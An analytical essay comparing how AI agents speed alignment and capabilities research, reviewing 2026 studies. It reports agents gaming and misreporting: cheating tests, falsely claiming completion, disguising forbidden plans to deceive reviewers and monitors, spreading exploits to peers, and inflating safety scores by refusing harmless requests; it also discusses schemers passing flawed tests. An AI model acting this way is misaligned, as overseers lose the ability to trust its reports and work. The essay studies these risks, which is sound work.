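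The agents' fixes preserved capabilities less well than Anthropic suggests in saying that they caused no degradation. The check covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and it disqualified a method only if the drop was too large to be chance. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capabilities are unchanged. A developer with a product to sell might well reject a fix that lowered scores this much.

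### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas in code and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

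For deception, the agents covered an average of 85 per cent of the distance over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. The gap between the best methods was much smaller, with Anthropic putting the agents' best 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal. Both methods rest on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, whereas the agents could see which benchmark an idea had failed on and try again. The lack of feedback is a large handicap under a geometric mean, since a good idea with one easily repaired fault can score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat.

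The other weakness is that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Retesting the winner on new questions would remove this advantage, but the published comparison uses the benchmarks on which the agents competed. Chen and colleagues accept both points and present the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

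In another test, they compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so agents of this quality seem to need little help thinking of methods when a reliable score exists. But the agents rely heavily on what people have already published. In the sycophancy run, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Without internet access, agents with a literature survey covered 29.4 per cent of the distance and agents without one covered 20.7 per cent, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

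The sycophancy runs also give the clearest indication of where programming skill helped. Agents that had to use a standard training procedure and could change only the training examples covered at most 6 per cent of the distance. Agents that could also program the training procedure covered 26.4 per cent. These are again single runs on one small model, but they fit the defenders' view that skill in machine-learning engineering directly helps alignment research.

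Cheating seemed rarer than in the April experiment, though the monitors may have missed some. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

### Larger models and larger bills

Small open models are very different from the systems that worry people, so Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had had some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. Within about 60 hours, the agents had tested more than 50 sets of training data and found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full process, scores 72 per cent.

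That is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favours the agents. They were directly trying to raise their score on a Petri audit of the ten failures, and the final figures came from the same kind of audit. Anthropic's full process has to address many other problems as well. The agents could write or select training examples but not change the training procedure, so their success depended less on programming than it did in the sycophancy runs.

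In two further experiments, a dozen Opus 4.8 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another dozen did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring attempts made the models look safe by having them refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and added a check for it. On the smaller model, the check disqualified the top attempt, which scored 48.0, and the best remaining attempt scored 21.6. Without the check, the winning attempt would have scored more than twice as high by making the model less useful.

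These runs are also evidence on whether safety research can make do with few chips. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes about 75 processor-hours. In the week-long runs, each agent had eight processors, for a total of about 16,000 processor-hours per experiment. Chen and colleagues worry that the gap will widen. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and agents can't test hundreds of fixes for a failure that takes that long to observe. The researchers expect alignment research on such failures to improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

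### Safety training, auditing and interpretability elsewhere

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a group led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system that automates a similar job with a much older model. The system attacks a target model with three automated jailbreaking methods and collects the attacks that succeed. It tests combinations of attack data and training methods in small trials, then runs full training with the most promising. It accepts the new version only if that version is safer and still follows instructions and answers harmless requests, and then it attacks the new version. Across four models, the average success rate of a type of attack not used in training fell from 86 to 31 per cent. The same attack succeeded between 57 and 85 per cent of the time against four leading commercial and open models.

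The research agent in this system was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It could manage because its job was narrow. People had chosen the available attacks and training methods and set the rules for accepting a new version, and ordinary software ran the training and the tests. The agent suggested recipes from these options and adjusted them when a trial went badly. On one of the four models, an existing training method on its own did exactly as well against the unfamiliar attack as the agent's recipe, so part of the credit belongs to the people who developed the existing methods.

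Auditing is harder to reduce to a fixed set of options, because the auditor doesn't know what it is looking for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, then questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. When the agent could also use a tool in which a helper model writes many different openings for the audited model to continue, the figure rose to 58 per cent. Most of the gain came on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the toughest training in secrecy.

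The investigating model was the same with and without the tool, so the whole improvement came from software that people had designed. Coding agents could presumably help build more such tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence and still did not help. The agent underused them, could not pick out the relevant evidence or failed to turn it into a guess, and it is not obvious that programming skill would fix these problems.

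Agents show a similar weakness in interpretability research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each of 20 concepts, the agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features. For Portuguese, for example, it had to find a feature that responds to text in Portuguese but not to English text about Portuguese. This required little programming, because the agents sent test sentences to a ready-made interface and read off the measurements.

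The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9), but did much worse at finding ones that make the model produce the concept when a researcher amplifies them (31.5 against 57.8). They could design sensible comparisons but often misread the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current tools for inspecting a model's internals have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Even good scores need careful interpretation, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that agreement between an agent's explanation and a human one can hide problems with the evaluation.

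People also still have an advantage in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that are building new benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human ideas, but those agents already had benchmarks and needed only a method that would do well on them. Together, the two findings suggest that the main need for people has shifted from inventing fixes to inventing tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that results that pass the tests may still mislead, because automated research can contain systematic errors that nobody notices.

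### Whether the work needed a leading model

Speeding up safety work justifies a lead in AI coding and research agents only if the leading agents produce results that slightly worse ones could not have produced. The experiments provide little evidence of such results.

| Experiment | Model behind the agents | What it indicates about weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | No weaker model tried |
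| Chen and colleagues, small models | Claude Opus 4.8 | No weaker model tried |
| Chen and colleagues, early Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | A weaker model improved a stronger one |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | A 2024 model was enough for choosing from a menu |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A small model gained 22.5 points from a better tool |
| Tan and colleagues | Ten models compared | Scores from 50.3 to 65.8, with the top three nearly level |

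Only Tan and colleagues gave the same safety task to many models. The models' scores rose with general ability, so using an agent well behind the frontier would have put a company at a real disadvantage. But the top three scores differed by less than the variation between runs: Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 65.8, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0. The older Opus 4.8 was only about three points behind. A company with the best model would have gained almost nothing on this task over a company with the third best.

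A much older model would probably not have been capable enough for the weak-to-strong experiment. Anthropic reports that the best Claude model of early 2025 could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, while Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take twelve hours. Working alone for days on an open research problem likely requires ability closer to that of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic didn't need its best model for the experiment. Its research staff were already using the stronger Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company published Opus 4.6's results.

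## Alignment questions that lack a reliable test

Most of the experiments above gave agents a score to improve, and the researchers put much of their effort into making that score trustworthy. Capabilities researchers usually have such a score already. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will behave well when it has a real chance to do harm, and they can't find out by giving it that chance. So they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Then they judge how well the results apply to the powerful model. If agents speed up the experiments but not that judgment, alignment research may well gain less from them than capabilities research.

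The fullest statement of this worry is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. They consider a research programme that fails while everyone believes it has succeeded, and they assume that its agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own). Sabotage by scheming agents is a separate danger, as is a programme that finds no solution, although people would then at least know that they had failed.

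### What a safety assessment has to get right

Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment as a series of generations. People and many copies of one agent work out how to align the next agent. They finish with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then joins the research on its successor. The estimate must also be calibrated, so that of the agents given a one per cent risk of scheming, about one in a hundred turns out to be a schemer.

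The plan needs a sound assessment in every generation. If each assessment had a 95 per cent chance of being sound, and the errors were independent, the chance of ten sound assessments in a row would be about 60 per cent.

Some of the work behind an assessment is crisp, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Fuzzy tasks do harm mainly when human judgement on them is systematically wrong, and the paper calls such tasks *hard to supervise*. Fuzziness alone does little harm, because people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph even though they can't state the criteria they use. The paper's historical example of systematic error is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Most of them accepted it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment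 of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

Physicists recovered from that mistake because they could keep testing. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have corrected their mistakes less well. In alignment, researchers might learn that an assessment was too optimistic from a deployed model doing serious damage. Carlsmith contrasts alignment with capabilities research in the same way. A team can restart a training run ruined by an agent's mistake, but it may not get a second attempt if the mistake ruins a safety case.

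Alignment and capabilities research differ only in degree here. As Carlsmith also points out, capabilities researchers have to interpret data and decide which experiments get the computing power, and agents that are bad at this will slow them down too. But these researchers eventually see whether the new model is better.

### Five tests with one flaw

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors in single results from errors in combining them. An error in a single result is simpler, such as when an agent reports that a model is honest but the test measured something else. An error in combining results occurs when each result is correct within its limits, but whoever adds them up treats them as more independent than they are. For example, ten papers might each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models acquire a character, an error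 in that theory would undermine all ten.

An invented case shows how large the second kind of error can be. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is a schemer. Out of 1,000 models in that position, 200 would be schemers and 800 would not. Agents then write five tests, each of which exposes 70 per cent of schemers, and models that aren't scheming always pass. If the tests miss schemers independently, the number of schemers that pass all five is 200 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.5.

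Now suppose that the agents built all five tests from one template, which contains a clue that the situation is a test. One in ten of the 200 schemers notices the clue and behaves well throughout, so 20 schemers pass all five tests. Each test still exposes 140 schemers, and its success rate therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

| Evidence | Schemers that pass, out of 200 | Chance that a model that passes is a schemer |
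|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Five tests with the shared flaw | 20.1 | 2.5% |
| A hundred tests with the shared flaw | 20.0 | 2.4% |
| Five tests with the flaw and one without it | 6.0 | 0.7% |

A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about forty. Ninety-five more tests from the same template would hardly change the correct estimate, while a single test without the flaw would cut it by more than two thirds. Agents are very good at producing tests from the same template, so an agent that writes tests twenty times as fast as a person does not make the assessment anywhere near twenty times as fast.

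In practice nobody would know about the clue, let alone that one schemer in ten notices it. The dependence between results can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier result that assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. If a developer tried to avoid the problem by relying on a handful of key papers, and an agent chose them, the developer would have to trust the agent's judgement about which evidence matters most.

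### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers also misread experiments and count the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, mainly because developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Leike similarly said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that such training may teach a model to avoid mistakes that people would find rather than mistakes in general.

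Agents also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. A research agent might name a test of scheming "scheming_test.py" and leave the file where the model under test can see its name. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Copies of one model also share their weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A reader of Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that relying on copies of one model removes this safeguard. The reader added that every part of research involves judgement calls, even what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can pick them out to check separately.

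Finally, aligning superhuman systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Unlike the other concerns, which apply to today's agents, this one is about later systems. None of these concerns is backed by a measurement. Nobody has compared how many undetected errors remain in human and AI-made alignment research, and they are hard to count. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

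If shared weights are a large part of the problem, a lead is of limited use here. A slightly weaker model from another company may be more useful for checking the best model's work than a second copy of the best model.

### Cheating, and cheating that spreads

Current models sometimes aim for a passing grade rather than a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' reports on two models from the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. These rates would be too high for ordinary work, because impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, but research includes many tasks that nobody can complete as specified.

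Results for newer models vary widely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. No cheating in 84 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. An OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

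That 7 per cent was a poor predictor of the same model's behaviour in other circumstances. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of these, 44 per cent cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96 per cent did when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the same change raised cheating from 17 to 58 per cent.

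Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record gave no verdict, compared with 82 per cent when it marked the cheat as accepted.

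In a safety assessment, agreement among agents is weak evidence if they read one another's work. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A bad method could also spread through the forum and leaderboard that Chen and colleagues' agents shared. Confirmed cheating was rare among those agents, but some of it was less crude than resubmitting an unchanged model. In ten attempts, the agent made training data that imitated the benchmark and tried to get it past the monitor, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

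Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule after the networks moved on to a second problem. The ranking of the models may not be stable, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

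Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on agents proving mathematical theorems and sharing a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a gap in the software that checked the proofs, fraudulent proofs entered the library, and the group then "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread between agents in some recent real incidents, because the agents that came across others' exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

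All these cases involve crisp tasks, where a person who looks closely can establish that an agent cheated. They show that some agents will choose approval over correctness. A safety assessment would need to know how often agents do this when nobody can tell whether the work is correct, and that rate is unknown.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike's longest-standing reply is that evaluation is easier than generation, in research as elsewhere. His 2022 proposal depends on this assumption, and he gave it as one of five grounds for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He explained it to 80,000 Hours with everyday examples: picking a good smartphone is much easier than building one, and anyone watching football can see that the ball went into the goal.

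He also had some evidence from randomised trials that his team ran at OpenAI. People looked for problems in summaries of texts, and those who received criticisms written by GPT-3.5 found 50 per cent more flaws. The criticisms did not have to be reliable, because people could reject the bad ones. The trials directly measured how much AI improved human checking, using a model that is very weak by today's standards.

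The everyday examples are less helpful than they look because the result in each is visible. Leike himself has called it an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without real-world feedback, for instance whether code is easier to check than to write if the checker can't run it. Judging a safety assessment is much like checking code without running it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Buyers can pick a good phone partly because few phones are designed to pass inspection and then fail. Another reader replied that it is unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research.

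The slogan understates Leike's concern about measurement. He told 80,000 Hours that he was much more concerned about knowing precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. He would reserve some methods, such as inspecting a model's internals, for validation and never train against them. This is sensible, and it amounts to adding the one unflawed test in the table, provided that the reserved method doesn't share the flaw.

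His January 2026 case rests on how much models' alignment has improved since early 2025, when new models that lied, cheated on tests and resorted to blackmail made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. By his account, the memo did not age well. Anthropic's best measure of alignment is automated auditing, the kind of test that Petri runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored much better on it than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5 scored better still two months later. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period. Simple additions to the training data were often enough to improve alignment. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but judges that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

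In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models do. Once they can't, he says, it will be more like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His minimum viable product is an AI that only has to match people at alignment research, so people could still follow its work. If it lacks judgement about which ideas are worth trying, it can try a great many, and people can have it replicate the most interesting results repeatedly.

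Replication removes chance errors but not shared ones, so agents that repeat all five flawed tests ten times will let the same 20 schemers through. Leike's lower target also leaves the hardest assessments to later agents. A commenter on *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* defends this, arguing that today's models are fairly smart and very aligned and can monitor the next generation. That may work for several generations, but each needs a sound assessment. Leike's results are good evidence that developers can correct misbehaviour they can observe, but they provide little evidence about misbehaviour that the audits miss.

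### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether its interpretation predicts anything new, and they have a good record of settling these questions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much worse. A lot of alignment research is normal science, so he would automate that part first and use it to improve people's ability to judge the conceptual part.

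He suggests that researchers could keep a recent result in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know the field can reproduce it with the AI's help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find out which forms of AI assistance help people notice them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, before relying on it for problems that people can't check.

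This answer goes further than Leike's slogan because it treats human judgement as something researchers can measure and improve. The experiments it relies on often need few chips, though Carlsmith warns that they would need more if researchers had to compare different ways of training large models from scratch.

The difficulty is in the last step, from the hardest problems people can grade to the ones they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to a task nobody can evaluate. They add that current methods for helping people check AI work mostly divide a question into parts, and lack a satisfactory way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is always partly conceptual, because someone has to fit the different kinds of evidence together. But he is cautiously optimistic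 that building an AI as good as top human alignment researchers won't take major conceptual advances.

He also takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies want agents that can do biology and physics, where evaluation is also difficult, so they will spend heavily on solving the evaluation problem. But they may solve it too late if they automate capabilities research before the other sciences.

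Chen and colleagues avoid the last step by having agents work only on failures that already have benchmarks. They cite the Bowkis paper in support, since fixing a benchmark in advance makes it less likely that flawed judgement will let errors through. This is the most modest of the three replies and the best supported, but its scope is limited. The benchmarks are stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict a new system's failures from those of earlier systems, but it would have to learn from failures that somebody had noticed.

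### Turning worries into questions

To create a benchmark, someone must first turn a vague worry into something measurable. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) calls this step formalisation and argues that it is the bottleneck. One of his examples is deceptive alignment, in which, roughly, a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Researchers would have to define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. In three of the five research agendas he considers, the researchers say explicitly that they have not found the right precise questions.

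In March 2026, Africa expected agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. He expected formalisation to speed up only about twofold, with no great change before September 2027. An agent can suggest twenty ways to define a concept, but a person still has to judge which one captures the original concern. He expected choosing research directions to be automated last. He therefore advised funders to stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments and to look for researchers with good judgement.

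Leike disagrees about how much this matters. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time. Suppose agents do technical work ten times as fast as people, but formalisation and similar judgements only twice as fast. If those judgements take a tenth of researchers' time, Amdahl's formula shows that alignment research speeds up by a factor of 7.1. If they take half, the factor is 3.3, and it could not exceed 4 even if agents did the technical work instantly.

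However, time is an imperfect measure. A researcher may settle on a definition in an afternoon, and if it is the wrong one, agents will spend thousands of hours answering the wrong question. Leike's figure also comes from a team that works largely on problems with a measure of progress, where someone has already done much of the formalising.

Africa's estimates are one researcher's judgement, and he says the quantitative evidence on formalisation is thin. He also says that tools for quickly deriving testable predictions from a proposed definition would overturn his estimates, because agents could then do much of the work that now has to wait for people. Until such tools exist, a company that further improves its coding agents will mostly speed up the part of alignment research that is already fast.

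## How coding and research agents speed capabilities research

Capabilities researchers also work mostly through code and experiments, and they usually know what they want to measure before they start. Suppose a team wants its next model to reach the same level of ability with less computing power. The team thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code for it, trains small models with and without the change, compares them and decides what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, describes much the same sequence for both safety and capabilities research. Agents now help at every step, though much more at some than at others.

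### From the idea to the analysis

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that working with highly capable models has left its staff with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Agents can also help researchers choose among ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But models struggle to turn a promising idea into an experiment that a team can run, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, they tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

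Writing code has changed the most. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90 per cent or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

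Agents also keep experiments running by fixing technical problems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

Anthropic routinely tests how much its models can speed up a training program that must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, and that a real training run should not be expected to become 52 times as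 fast. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative, and shows that Claude has become far better than people at this task. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic check, so it is as clearly defined as research gets.

Agents are less reliable when interpreting results. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A capabilities team that believed such a finding might spend weeks of computing time following it up.

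Epoch AI grades agents' work by the standard it applies to its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. Hong and colleagues point out that work scoring 65 per cent can't simply replace an employee's, because somebody has to find and correct the mistakes. The test understates how much agents can do, because Epoch AI removed a chart-making task once a model could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI's staff study AI systems rather than build them, so the results are a better guide to agents' planning and interpretation than to their engineering in a laboratory.

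### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude Code between January and March 2026, took a direction that led the work off course. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better plan. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

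Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. When the company ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of a researcher's decisions were bad. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent does suggest that the models' judgement is improving, because every model faced the same moments.

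Anthropic replies that capabilities research may not need much judgement of this kind. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. People can then spend nearly all their time choosing directions, and each can supervise far more experiments. This seems right, and it makes capabilities research easier to automate than alignment research, where deciding what to measure is often the hard part. But a researcher who supervises ten times as many experiments still needs the computing power to run them.

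### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures lines of code, not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, has analysed what the figure implies. Suppose engineers once spent half their time on coding and half on other work, such as planning and discussion, and that each line of code required a fixed amount of that other work. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous coding could then only double the amount of code they wrote. An eightfold rise means that engineers now write much more code for each hour of other work. The additional code probably adds less to their overall output per line than the original code did. If, for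 illustration, overall output grew with the square root of both code and other work, eight times the code with the same amount of other work would raise output by a factor of about 2.8.

Some of the additional code is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes, though useful, were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

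People or other agents also have to check the code. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, and found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Passing automatic tests can also be a poor sign of quality. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed a person's review. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the staff's opinions of Claude's code suggest that this gap has narrowed.

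A shortage of computing power is harder to overcome. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that give large gains only in large training runs. In a hypothetical example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A team could easily dismiss the idea after the small run, and the large one takes 100,000 times as much computing power. Davidson expects this to slow an intelligence explosion only slightly, given how companies probably measure their algorithmic progress. Still, agents can't test such ideas without large runs.

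### How much faster the researchers are

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. That condition excludes work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

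There is good reason to distrust such answers. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The trial is too old to indicate how much today's agents help, but it shows that people can misjudge even whether a tool helps them. METR (2026) also judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, included in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty people have in giving well-calibrated answers to such questions.

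Anthropic and its critics also disagree about what a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI helped its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. Redwood Research disputes this in its essay on the fourfold figure, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. It understands that the AI Futures Project's model would put the required speedup at about eight times.

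### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Measuring progress directly avoids some of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest outside evidence that agents speed up capabilities research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

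The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considered for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

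METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. A pace 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

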